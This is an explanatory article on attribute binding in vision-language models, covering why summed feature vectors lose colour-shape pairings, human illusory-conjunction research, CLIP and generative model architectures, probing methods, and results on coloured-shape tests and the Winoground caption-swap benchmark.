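# Attribute binding in vision-language models: multi-object test images, caption-swap benchmarks and what probing has found

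## What attribute binding is and how vision-language models process an image

Attribute binding is the ability to keep track of which attributes, such as colour, belong to which object in a scene. Suppose one picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a blue square and a red circle. The list "red, blue, square, circle" describes both pictures equally well, because they differ only in which colour goes with which shape. A viewer who reports a blue square in the first picture has made a binding error, combining features that are present in the scene but belong to different objects.

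Vision-language models are neural networks that process images together with text, either to match pictures with captions or to answer questions about a picture. They make binding errors too. For *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 images containing groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars or cups, and asked seven models about the colours and positions of individual objects. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the colour or position of another object in the group on 5.79% of the questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9.31%, and LLaVA-1.5, a much older open model, on 34.01%. The stronger models make fewer of these errors, but the errors still account for half of Qwen3-VL-Plus's wrong answers.

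### Why adding up features loses the pairing

A neural network represents a scene as vectors, which are lists of numbers. A vector can lose a binding if, for example, its four positions stand for red, blue, square and circle, and each position is 1 when its feature is present.

| Scene | First object | Second object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
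| Blue square, red circle | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

The two scenes have identical sums, so no method that uses only the sum can recover which scene produced it. This is true for any vectors r, b, s and c of the same length that represent red, blue, square and circle, not just vectors of zeros and ones, because the order of addition doesn't matter: (r + s) + (b + c) = (b + s) + (r + c). This type of representation, a bag of concepts, records which features are present but not which belong together. With three objects, three colours and three shapes, six different pairings share one sum, and with six of each, 720 pairings do.

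Frank Rosenblatt, who built one of the first neural networks, described a simple form of the binding problem in 1961, according to *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020). The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg later named it the "superposition catastrophe".

One way to remove the ambiguity is to reserve a position in the vector for every conjunction, or combination of feature values. If the four positions stand for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, the first scene becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second (0, 1, 1, 0). *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the earlier kind of vector a feature code and this kind an object code. It defines binding as specifying a scene's object code, which records which objects exist in the scene and which do not.

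One drawback of an object code is its size. Eight colours and eight shapes need 16 positions in a feature code and 64 in an object code. Adding eight textures raises these to 24 and 512. Greff and colleagues stress a second drawback, which is that features specific to each object have no common format, making objects hard to compare. The position for "red square" has no more in common with the one for "red circle" than with the one for "blue circle", so a network has to relearn whatever it learns about red things for every shape.

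In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) use this trade-off to argue that binding errors are a sign that a model has reusable features. A model with a separate code for each combination of color and shape might mistake one object for another, but it would have no separate representation of "red" to attach to the wrong shape.

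A system can also compromise between the two codes. It can keep one feature vector per object without adding them up, so that the first scene remains the pair (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). This requires separating the objects first. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) describes a common arrangement in which one network picks out the objects and a second identifies their attributes, which requires more weights. Another option is to multiply each object's colour vector by its shape vector before adding, which produces a table of numbers with an entry for each combination of a colour coordinate and a shape coordinate. With the zeros and ones used above, this table is the same as the object code.

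### The binding problem in psychology

Psychologists found the same difficulty in human vision. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register features such as colour and orientation early, automatically and across the whole visual field at once. They identify objects later, by directing attention to one location after another, and attention is the "glue" that joins the features at each location. The theory predicts that searching for a conjunction of features should be slow. In the first experiment, people searched for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, which took about 60 milliseconds per letter scanned. When the target had a feature that no other letter shared, because it was either blue or an S, each additional letter in the display added about 3 milliseconds.

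If attention joins features, then without attention they should sometimes be joined wrongly. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, studied such errors. For example, a person looking at a red rose in a grey vase might see a green rose or a red vase. Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes one of their experiments. Viewers saw a brief flash of three coloured letters with black digits on either side. They had to report the digits first, which drew attention away from the letters, and then say whether a target such as a red N had appeared. They wrongly reported the target on 35% of displays that lacked it but contained both of its features, such as a green N, a red X and a blue S. They also reported it on 22% of displays that had the N but no red, such as a green N, a brown X and a blue S.

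A person can report a red N by misjudging green as red, which is not a binding error. The second kind of display provides an estimate of how often such mistakes happen, 22%, so the extra 13 points are the evidence for misbinding. Xu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to models when they count separately the answers that match no object in the group. Gemini-3.5-Flash gave such answers on 9.66% of questions, more often than it made binding errors.

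Later work has challenged the theory more than the phenomenon. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, argue that most reported illusory conjunctions involve items so close together that they interfere with each other's perception. This effect, known as crowding, can be explained without assuming that attention binds features together. Illusory conjunctions between distant items do occur, but several of the pair's early experiments failed to produce them. When the errors did appear, they depended on the target letter's position relative to the digits, and hardly at all on the position of the letter that supplied the wrong colour.

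Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, suggest that the binding problem may arise only from the assumption that the brain processes features separately. They argue in part that artificial networks process images well without any step that separates and rebinds features. This argument about networks is hard to reconcile with the results of Campbell and colleagues, which show that networks of this type do confuse feature pairings. They gave four commercial models from 2024 a version of the search task. The models were always right when the target had a unique colour. When only its combination of features distinguished the target, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number of objects rose.

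### The dual encoder: one vector for the image, one for the caption

A dual encoder turns an image into one vector and a text into another, and compares the two. Radford and colleagues trained the best-known example, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

In the versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer, the vision encoder first cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 14-by-14-pixel patches yields a 16-by-16 grid, or 256 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and adds one more vector, the summary token, which doesn't correspond to any particular region. In each layer of the network, an operation called attention then computes, for every token, a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens. Binding can fail as early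 as this stage if information about one object's colour ends up in another object's tokens.

After the last layer, CLIP keeps only the summary token. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes how a matrix multiplication turns this token into the final image vector. The multiplication can discard information. This step is the main bottleneck in the design because everything about the scene has to fit into a single vector. If the network combines features by something like addition, it will produce the same vector for both of the scenes above.

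The caption goes through a comparable process. A text encoder processes its words, and a second matrix turns the vector at the end-of-text marker into the caption's vector. "A red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" contain the same words, so the text encoder has to preserve their order or grouping in some form, or the binding disappears on the text side. (The benchmark Winoground consists of caption pairs with this property.)

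The last step is the comparison. CLIP scores an image vector v and a caption vector t by their cosine similarity,

cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (|v| |t|),

where v · t multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the results, and the bars denote length. If both encoders produced bags of concepts, the picture of the red square and blue circle would have the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), and so would the right caption and the wrong one. Both would score 4 / (2 × 2) = 1, a tie. A binding can also be lost at this step when both vectors contain it, because the image encoder may store it in coordinates that the text encoder uses for something else.

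Training adjusts both encoders together. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that CLIP computes all N × N similarities for a batch of N image-caption pairs, and that training raises the similarities of the N true pairs relative to the others.

### The generative model: from patches to a written answer

Gemini, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA belong to a different type, generative vision-language models, which feed image tokens into a language model that writes an answer. Huang and colleagues point out that these models use the full set of patch tokens, so they don't need to compress the scene into one summary token. Bindings can still fail at any of four stages.

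1. The vision encoder produces the patch tokens, much as in CLIP. At the outset, location does the binding: a patch from the middle of the red square contains red and nothing else. But a patch on the border of two objects contains parts of both, and attention between patches can carry features from one object to another.
2. A small network called the projector converts the patch tokens into vectors of the size that the language model takes as input. Some projectors also merge neighbouring tokens to save computation. If two objects sit side by side, merging can produce a token with two colours and two shapes in it, which is the sum problem on a small scale.
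3. The language layers process the image tokens and the words of the question in one sequence. For the question "What colour is the square?" they have to find the tokens that belong to the square and bring the colour from there to the place where the answer will begin. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports evidence for two such steps, with middle layers identifying the object and later layers sharpening its attributes. The search may land on the wrong object, or on two at once.
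4. The model writes its answer one token at a time. In a description of ten objects it also has to keep its place, and an attribute that the earlier stages handled correctly can still end up in the sentence about a different object.

A wrong answer does not reveal which stage caused the error. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, 78% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's binding errors and 85% of Qwen3-VL-Plus's gave the value of an adjacent object. Most of the groups had only three members, so an object chosen at random from the rest would be adjacent roughly 60% of the time, and the excess is real but smaller than the percentages suggest. Either leakage between neighbouring patches in the vision encoder or an imprecise search in the language layers would explain this pattern. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (2026) points out that accuracy characterises binding only at the output,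 and therefore examines the model's internal vectors layer by layer.

### Three ways to look inside a model

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. Researchers run the unchanged model on thousands of scenes, record the vector z at a chosen point, and train the probe to answer a question such as "Is there a red square?" The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum w · z + b and converts it into a probability. If the probe succeeds on new scenes, the vector contains the information. No probe could succeed on the sums in the table above, because they are equal for the two scenes. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form the probe is too simple to extract, so Huang and colleagues compare linear probes with more flexible ones. However, a powerful probe that receives the colours and shapes at each location can work out the pairing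 itself, even if the model has not.

Representational similarity analysis needs no classifier. Researchers measure how similar the model's vectors are for each pair of scenes in a set and arrange the results in a matrix. They then calculate the correlation between this matrix and the one a hypothesis predicts. For the two scenes at the start, a bag of concepts predicts a cosine similarity of 1, while an object code predicts 0. The method covers the whole representation, so it may miss binding that takes up only a few of a thousand dimensions.

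Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal vectors during a run to test whether they affect its answer. Suppose a model is shown the red square and blue circle and correctly answers that the square is red. Researchers run it on the second scene, where the square is blue, and save the internal vectors. They then rerun the first scene, substituting the saved vectors at one layer and a few token positions. If the answer switches to "blue", the vectors at those positions influence the answer. Replacing every image token at the first language layer is less informative, because it amounts to showing the model the other picture, so the answer would be expected to change. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, and mixing two runs may put the network in a state that never arises in ordinary use.

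Probes and similarity analysis find information that can be decoded, whereas patching tests whether the model uses it. Suppose we add a fifth number to the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), equal to +1 for the first scene and −1 for the second. A probe that reads this number will distinguish the scenes every time. But if the model's next layer gives it a weight of zero, the model will treat the two scenes as the same, and its answers about the colour of the square will be no better than guesses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their own high probe scores may reflect information that the model's later stages cannot access. Some studies therefore combine both kinds of method, including *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), which examines how transformers retrieve an attribute when given the object.

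## How coloured-shape scenes are designed to test binding

The methods just described all need images on which a model that has lost the bindings answers differently from one that has kept them. Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to this. If a picture shows a banana beside a strawberry, a model that has learned the usual colour of bananas can answer "yellow" without using the picture. Researchers therefore draw scenes of coloured shapes and choose the objects, positions and answer options so that a model can work out the answer only from how the features are paired.

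### Blocking the shortcuts

The designer combines every colour in a set with every shape in another, and each combination is a possible object. If all combinations appear equally often, an object's shape does not predict its colour, so a model cannot guess the colour from the shape, as it could with a banana. Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, crossed eight colours with three solids (cube, sphere and cylinder) to get 24 objects. Campbell and colleagues crossed eight colours with eight flat shapes for one of their tasks, which gives 64.

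To test binding, a scene needs at least two objects that differ in both colour and shape. A single red square has one colour and one shape, which can be paired in only one way, so a model can describe it correctly from a bag of concepts (an unordered list of the colours and shapes present). Adding a red circle doesn't help, because swapping the two objects' colours leaves the picture unchanged.

Whether a scene tests binding also depends on the wrong answers. Suppose the scene holds a red square and a blue circle, and the model has to choose between "red square" and "green triangle". It can reject "green triangle" without binding, because nothing in the picture is green or triangular. Wrong answers such as "red circle" and "blue square" can't be ruled out this way, because every word in them describes something in the scene. When a test mixes both kinds of wrong answer, a model that treats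 the scene as a bag of concepts, without tracking which colour belongs to which shape, will score above chance, so a model has to beat that score to show evidence of binding.

Position can also reveal the answer. If the red object were usually on the left, a model could learn to answer "red" for whatever is on the left. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes drawn on a grid, where each object is the correct answer equally often at each position and the other objects are shuffled among the remaining positions. Each object also fills a block of exactly four 28-pixel patches, so no patch of that size contains parts of two objects. This rules out one way features can mix before the network does any processing.

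The last precaution applies whenever someone trains a model or a probe on the scenes. With only 24 possible objects, a network can learn a separate response to each one, much like the object code described earlier. To test whether it has learned anything more general, the designer leaves some conjunctions out of the training data. For instance, the network might see red spheres and blue cubes during training, but red cubes only in the test.

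### CLIP with one object and with two

Lewis and colleagues built three sets of images to test binding. For each image, CLIP had to pick the right label from five. In the single-object set, the four wrong labels were other combinations of colour and shape. In the two-object set, two of the wrong labels paired one object's colour with the other's shape. For an image of a red cube and a yellow sphere, for example, the right label could be "red cube" and the wrong ones "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two labels drawn at random. The relational set used labels such as "cylinder in front of cube", with wrong labels that reversed the order of the shapes, reversed the relation or named a shape that was not in the image.

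| Image set | CLIP as released, held-out objects | CLIP after further training, training objects | CLIP after further training, held-out objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 92.39% | 98.98% | 78.54% |
| Two objects | 31.40% | 86.91% | 0.25% |
| Relations | 0.00% | 49.59% | 0.00% |

CLIP as released recognises a single coloured shape with few errors, so its failure on two objects does not come from an inability to recognise colours or shapes. Lewis and colleagues describe its 31.40% accuracy as close to chance. Blind guessing among the five labels would give 20%, but a model that treated the scene as a bag of concepts would reject the two random labels, which always contain an absent feature, and guess among the other three. It would score 33%, very near CLIP's score. The errors also fit this reading, because in 98% of them CLIP chose a label with either the right colour or the right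 shape.

The average combines quite different scores. CLIP as released scored 27.02% on the training objects, 31.40% on the held-out ones and 7.17% on a validation set in which the right label was always "brown cube" or "green cylinder". It had not been trained on any of these images, so the split into training and test sets doesn't explain the differences. A pure bag of concepts would score the same on all three sets. CLIP is evidently biased towards some labels for reasons that have little to do with the pairing in the picture, and when a test has few distinct objects, this bias can be mistaken for binding or its absence.

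Further training shows why held-out conjunctions are necessary. The model scored 86.91% on the training objects, which on its own would look like a large step towards binding, but it was right only once in 400 images (0.25%) on new conjunctions, much worse than guessing. The way Lewis and colleagues divided the objects may explain this. "Red cube" and "blue cylinder" were both held out, and swapping their colours produces "blue cube" and "red cylinder", which had both been correct answers in training. A model that had learned to favour previously correct labels would choose one of these swapped labels nearly every time. The 0.25% is good evidence that the training did not teach binding, but it understates what the model can distinguish. A split that also held out the swapped combinations would separate a failure to bind from a preference for previously correct labels.

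Lewis and colleagues also tried replacing CLIP's text encoder with formulas that build the vector for a phrase from the vectors for its words. One formula represents "red" as a matrix and multiplies it by the vector for "cube". It scored 99.41% on the training objects of the two-object set and 0.08% on the held-out ones. Adding the word vectors scored 21.37% on the held-out objects. Neither the matrix formula nor addition was enough to make binding carry over to new objects, at least with CLIP's image vectors left unchanged.

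CLIP's score of zero on relations also calls for caution. All the held-out images showed a cylinder in front of a cube, and the correct label was either "cylinder in front of cube" or "cube behind cylinder". CLIP's errors were split exactly in half between labels that reversed the shapes and labels that reversed the relation. This would happen if CLIP always scored one particular wrong label highest, such as "cube in front of cylinder", whatever the picture. If the held-out images had also included cubes in front of cylinders, this fixed preference would sometimes have been right. A score of exactly zero suggests that the model is following some rule, but that rule may concern only the wording of the labels.

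### Feature overlap and feature triplets

Scenes with the same number of objects can differ greatly in how many chances they offer for confusion. Campbell and colleagues measured this by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature.

A red square, a blue circle and a green triangle form no triplet because no two of them have anything in common. Now take the four conjunctions of two colours and two shapes: red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. Leave out the blue circle, and the remaining three form a triplet, since the red square shares its colour with the red circle and its shape with the blue square. The same is true whichever object is left out, so the scene has four triplets. In general, a triplet consists of one object, a second that shares its colour and a third that shares its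 shape. A scene with every conjunction of m colours and n shapes therefore contains

mn(m − 1)(n − 1)

triplets, which is 4 for two colours and two shapes and 36 for three of each.

Triplets are worth counting because each one is an opportunity for a particular mistake. In the one above, blue and circle each belong to only one object, and joining them gives a blue circle. If the scene contains just those three objects, reporting a blue circle is an obvious binding error. If the scene also contains a blue circle, the same confusion may show up only as an item listed twice or left out. The triplet count therefore measures opportunities for confusion better than it predicts which wrong object will appear in the answer.

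In the scene description task, Campbell and colleagues showed four commercial models (GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) flat scenes of 10 to 15 objects and rendered scenes of 8 to 12. The models had to list every object with its features. They were scored by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn a model's list into the true one. The researchers varied how many colours and shapes appeared in a scene, which changed the number of triplets without changing the number of objects. Errors increased with the number of objects and the number of triplets, and the scenes with the most triplets produced the most errors. Image generators showed the same pattern when people checked the generated pictures against descriptions with many triplets.

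This supports the idea that shared features cause interference, but edit distance counts a missing object as an error just as it counts a swapped colour. Scenes with many triplets also contain many similar objects, and a model listing a dozen of them may be more likely to skip or repeat some. To show that the additional errors are binding errors, one would have to count how often the features of a wrongly listed object all occur elsewhere in the scene, and compare that with the rate expected from random mistakes.

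The models given the search task described in the first section also had to count objects. They were accurate with up to five objects but much worse with six or more, and they made the most errors when all the objects looked the same. Campbell and colleagues attribute the counting errors to the same interference, but identical objects have no differing features to exchange, so errors in counting them can't be binding errors in the sense used here.

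A comparison from their work on visual analogies comes closer to isolating the effect of showing several objects together. The models had to name all the features of three pairs of coloured shapes, shown either in one image or in three separate images. GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 85% with one image to 100% with three, and GPT-4o's from 97% to 100%. The other two models scored 100% even with one image. GPT-4V could evidently recognise every shape and colour, and it made mistakes only when all three pairs were in one image.

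Assouel and colleagues compared scenes with high and low feature overlap. (The paper calls high overlap "low entropy".) The high-overlap scenes fill a 2 × 2 grid with all four combinations of two colours and two shapes, or a 3 × 3 grid with all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes. The low-overlap scenes fill the same grids, but no two objects share a colour or shape. By the formula above, the 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 high-overlap scenes have 4 and 36 triplets respectively, and the low-overlap scenes have none. The task is to complete a sentence that names all the objects but one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, named the missing object correctly in 89.9% of low-overlap scenes and 51.2% of high-overlap scenes. LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 2023, fell from 70.3% to 27.5%.

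Because the number of objects and the layout stay the same, crowding can't explain these drops. The low-overlap version does not require binding. If the picture contains red, blue, green and yellow, and the sentence already includes the first three, the missing object must be yellow, and the missing shape can be worked out the same way. The low-overlap version is therefore a useful check that the model can follow the task and detect the features.

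A model can solve even the high-overlap version without binding, by counting features. In the vectors from the first section, which have positions for red, blue, square and circle, the four objects add up to (2, 2, 2, 2). The three objects in the sentence, say red square, red circle and blue square, add up to (2, 1, 2, 1). The difference is (0, 1, 0, 1), a blue circle. So a perfect score on this task would not prove that a model binds features. But the large drop shows that the models do not do this subtraction reliably and that shared features disrupt whatever they do instead.

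### Comparing images that share no colours

All the tests so far involve words, so an error could come from either the image or the text. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) compares images only with other images. A query image might show a red circle on the left and a green square on the right. The encoder turns the query and four candidate images into vectors, and the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the query counts as its answer. The correct candidate also has a circle on the left and a square on the right, but in two new colours, such as blue and yellow. Of the three wrong candidates, two swap the positions of the shapes and one has two circles.

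The colours have to change because if the correct image also contained red and green, an encoder could find it by matching colours alone. With this change, the test measures whether the encoder binds shape to position, with colour as a distraction, rather than whether it binds colour to shape.

Chung and Kim tested 26 vision encoders on 500 trials each. Random guessing among the four candidates would score 25%. An encoder that represented only shapes, without colour or position, could rule out the candidate with two circles but would have to guess among the other three, scoring 33%. Only Barlow Twins (44.6%) and VICReg (43.6%), both trained on images without captions, clearly beat that figure. The three versions of CLIP scored between 12.6% and 13.8%.

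A score that far below chance can't come from a bag of shapes or from guessing. Something in the wrong candidates must make their vectors more similar to the query than the correct one is, perhaps because particular colours resemble each other. The result is stronger evidence about what dominates similarity between CLIP's image vectors than about what the vectors contain, since a small part of a vector could record the arrangement and have almost no effect on the cosine.

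A second task in the same paper shows why it is important to calculate what a shortcut would score. The encoder has to separate pairs of images with the same arrangement of shapes from pairs with different arrangements, again ignoring colour. Half of the different pairs swap the two shapes, and half replace one shape with another. Barlow Twins, VICReg and three other encoders scored exactly 75.0%. An encoder that detected every replacement but no swaps would get the same score, because swaps make up about a quarter of all pairs. This is a good reason to use the task as a control rather than a test of binding, as Chung and Kim do.

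### Rendered scenes and photographs

Flat shapes on a plain background are easy to control but look very little like the images that people usually give to these models. CLEVR, a dataset that Justin Johnson and colleagues published in 2017, is somewhat more realistic. Its computer-rendered scenes show cubes, spheres and cylinders with shadows and perspective, and the objects can partly hide one another. Lewis and colleagues followed its design, and Campbell and colleagues used similar scenes alongside their flat ones. These rendered scenes use the same colour-by-shape grid as the flat ones.

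However, errors are harder to interpret in realistic scenes. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people search for a yellow square in flat scenes or a yellow cube in rendered ones. Even when the target was the only object of its shape, people made more errors in the rendered version, possibly because shading and partial hiding make cubes and spheres harder to tell apart. A model may have the same trouble, so a rendered test needs a condition in which one feature is enough to identify the target. If performance drops there too, some of the errors come from perception rather than binding.

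Assouel and colleagues used PUG (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics), which uses a video-game engine, to make 200 images of two animals on a beach, in a salt desert or in a museum. The animals are camels, dolphins and elephants, and each is green, red or white. The scenes look fairly realistic, but a dolphin's colour is as unpredictable as a square's, so knowledge about animals doesn't help in guessing it. The animals' positions vary slightly between images, but one is always clearly to the left of the other.

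Designers who use real photographs have to find suitable scenes instead of constructing them. For InstaBind-Lite, Xu and colleagues looked for groups of objects of the same kind that differ in colour, such as a row of cars. They took 230 of the 524 images from existing research datasets and 277 from the web, and photographed 17 themselves. They discarded pictures with heavy overlap, strong reflections, tiny objects or doubtful colours. In a row of cars, a model can't identify the red one from the usual colour of cars. It has to match "red" to a position such as "leftmost", whereas in the drawn scenes it has to match colour to shape.

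The 9,580 questions test this pairing in four ways. Some give the position and ask for the colour ("What colour is the leftmost car?"), and others give the colour and ask for the position. A third type identifies the object by its neighbour ("What colour is the car to the right of the red car?"), and the fourth asks for a yes or no ("Is the middle car red?"). Because Xu and colleagues recorded the colour and position of every object, they could check whether a wrong answer matched another member of the group. For people, colour refers to their upper clothing. The questions don't test shape, texture or material.

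When a wrong answer matches another object's colour, the match can be a coincidence. A model that mistakes dark blue for black will appear to have made a binding error if a black car is nearby. An experiment by Xu and colleagues gives an idea of how often this happens. They cropped the images closely around the target object, which removed most of the competing objects, and asked for its colour again. The rate of answers that matched another member of the group fell from 34.33% to 15.21% for LLaVA-1.5, but rose from 7.16% to 8.97% for Gemini-3.5-Flash and from 8.89% to 10.02% for Qwen3-VL-Plus.

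With the other objects mostly out of view, the remaining matches are probably mostly misjudged colours. The 19-point difference for LLaVA-1.5 is therefore strong evidence of binding errors. The two commercial models show no such difference, so many of the answers counted as binding errors in their results may not be binding errors. The comparison is imperfect because cropping also changes the wording of the question and may make an object harder to recognise, which would inflate the rate for the crops. Still, Treisman and Schmidt needed a control condition to separate misjudged colours from misbinding in people, and tests of models need one too.

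### Scores of recent models

The clearest recent scores come from the search task. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested models in or before June 2026 by asking whether a display contained a red T. The other letters were red Ls and black Ts, so every display contained red letters and Ts, even when the target was absent. The results below are for displays of 32 letters.

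| Model | Correct with 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering at once | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Each figure comes from 50 displays, so 98% means one error. All the models scored 100% when the target was the only red letter. On this task, by mid-2026 the best models showed almost none of the steep decline that Campbell and colleagues reported for 2024 models.

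The older models' failures may also be weaker evidence of poor binding than their scores suggest. A binding error in this task would join the colour of one object to the shape of another, such as reporting a red T when the display contains only red Ls and black Ts. Wick found that such false reports were very rare and that nearly all the errors were missed targets, which are failures of search rather than binding. GPT-4o's 50% thus means that it answered "no" to almost every crowded display.

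Zhang and colleagues found errors of both kinds when they tested three small models (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B) on scenes of 4 to 256 objects in August 2025. When the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares, the models missed a yellow square in at most 9% of the scenes that had one. In the largest scenes without a yellow square, they reported one more than half the time. Misbinding would produce this error, but so would a general tendency to answer "yes" to crowded scenes. In rendered scenes with textured yellow cubes among the distractors, the models often missed the target but almost never reported one that was absent. Averaging the two kinds of error into one accuracy figure would hide this difference.

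In *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), when the target was defined by both shape and colour, GPT-4o's accuracy also fell as the number of distractors increased. It did not fall when a single feature was enough to identify the target.

A model can score low on coloured shapes for reasons other than binding. *ShapeCodeBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could write a program that redraws a scene of shapes exactly. Across all difficulty levels, neither model succeeded on more than 2.7% of the scenes at any setting. GPT-5.5 often came close but made small errors in the numbers that describe the shapes. A circle drawn slightly out of place counts as a failure even if its colour is right.

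It is less clear why the newer models do better at search. They may examine the objects one at a time, as people are thought to do. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to write down each object's coordinates in turn before answering, and found that this eliminated binding errors. GPT-5.5's behaviour in Wick's test is compatible with such a search, since it wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each letter added to a display that contained the target. But Claude Opus 4.8 reached the same accuracy with a median of about five tokens per display in total, far too few to list 32 letters, so if it searches one by one, it does so without writing down the steps.

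## Winoground: matching two images to two captions made of the same words

Winoground, a 2022 benchmark, uses photographs and ordinary sentences instead of coloured-shape scenes and simple wording. Each item has two images and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order. One item pairs "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" with "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". In the first picture the plants are around the bulb, and in the second they are inside it.

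### Four hundred handmade items

For *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had four expert annotators write captions and search the Getty Images library for matching photographs. The two captions in each item had to contain the same words or word parts in a different order, and the annotator had to prefer the intended pairings to the swapped ones. This produced 400 items, each with two images and two captions. Each caption matches only one of the two images, so favouring the more natural sentence doesn't help a model.

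In 141 items, the captions swap objects, as in the lightbulb example. In 233, they swap what the annotators called relations, which include verbs, adjectives, prepositions and adverbs. In the remaining 26, they swap both or change a word's part of speech ("it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire").

A strict test of attribute binding moves an adjective from one object to another, as when a blue bat and a green ball become a green bat and a blue ball. Most such items fall under "relation", together with swaps like "a person stands and a dog sits". The annotators also used 70 finer tags, of which 24 involve an adjective and only five a colour. Thrush and colleagues don't report how many items have each tag, but if the items were spread evenly across the tags, about 29 of the 400 would be colour swaps. This estimate is crude, but Winoground clearly tests which object plays which role much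 more than which object has which colour.

### The three scores and their chance levels

Call the images 0 and 1, and number the captions to match. Let s₀₁ be the model's similarity score for image 0 with caption 1, and so on. The correct pairs are then s₀₀ and s₁₁. An item can pass three tests:

- **Text score:** each image prefers its own caption, so s₀₀ > s₀₁ and s₁₁ > s₁₀.
- **Image score:** each caption prefers its own image, so s₀₀ > s₁₀ and s₁₁ > s₀₁.
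- **Group score:** all four inequalities hold.

If a model assigns the four scores at random, each of the two inequalities in the text score holds half the time. They involve different numbers, so they are independent, and both hold 1/4 of the time. The same goes for the image score. The group score requires s₀₀ and s₁₁ to be the two highest of the four numbers. Each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the top two, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.67%.

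A model can do worse than chance. If its text encoder gave both captions the same vector, every item would fail all three tests, because s₀₀ would equal s₀₁ and s₁₀ would equal s₁₁. Here is a less extreme failure, with invented scores for the lightbulb item:

| | "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" |
|---|---|---|
| Image 0, plants around the bulb | 0.31 | 0.30 |
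| Image 1, plants inside the bulb | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, so the item passes the text score. But image 0 scores higher than image 1 with both captions. The second caption scores 0.30 with image 0, the wrong image, and 0.27 with image 1, the right one, so the item fails the image score and therefore the group score.

### Results in 2022

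For a human baseline, at least ten crowd workers looked at each combination of image and caption and said whether the two matched. The share who said yes served as the similarity score. Thrush and colleagues compared the workers with twelve kinds of model, including these:

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |
| VinVL | 37.75% | 17.75% | 14.50% |
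| FLAVA, with its matching classifier | 32.25% | 20.50% | 14.25% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75% | 10.50% | 8.00% |
| Random scores | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |

No model beat chance on the image or group score. When both photographs came from the same photo series, most models had a group score of zero. Thrush and colleagues took this as a sign that the models scored one image higher whatever the caption, or one caption higher whatever the image.

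### What else the items demand

Some items are difficult for reasons unrelated to word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), Diwan, Berry and colleagues went through the whole benchmark and tagged these items. An item can have more than one tag.

| Tag | Items | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Not compositional | 30 | The shared words mean different things, as in "banana split" |
| Ambiguous | 46 | A caption fits both images, or doesn't quite fit either |
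| Visually difficult | 38 | The deciding detail is small, blurred or in the background |
| Unusual image | 56 | The picture is unrealistic or very odd |
| Unusual text | 50 | The wording is awkward, as in "the water rests below the sail" |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | The item needs outside knowledge, such as which animals are cold-blooded |
| No tag | 171 | |

CLIP beat chance on all three scores only for the 30 non-compositional items. Its group score was zero on the visually difficult items, and some of those images may lack the necessary detail at CLIP's resolution.

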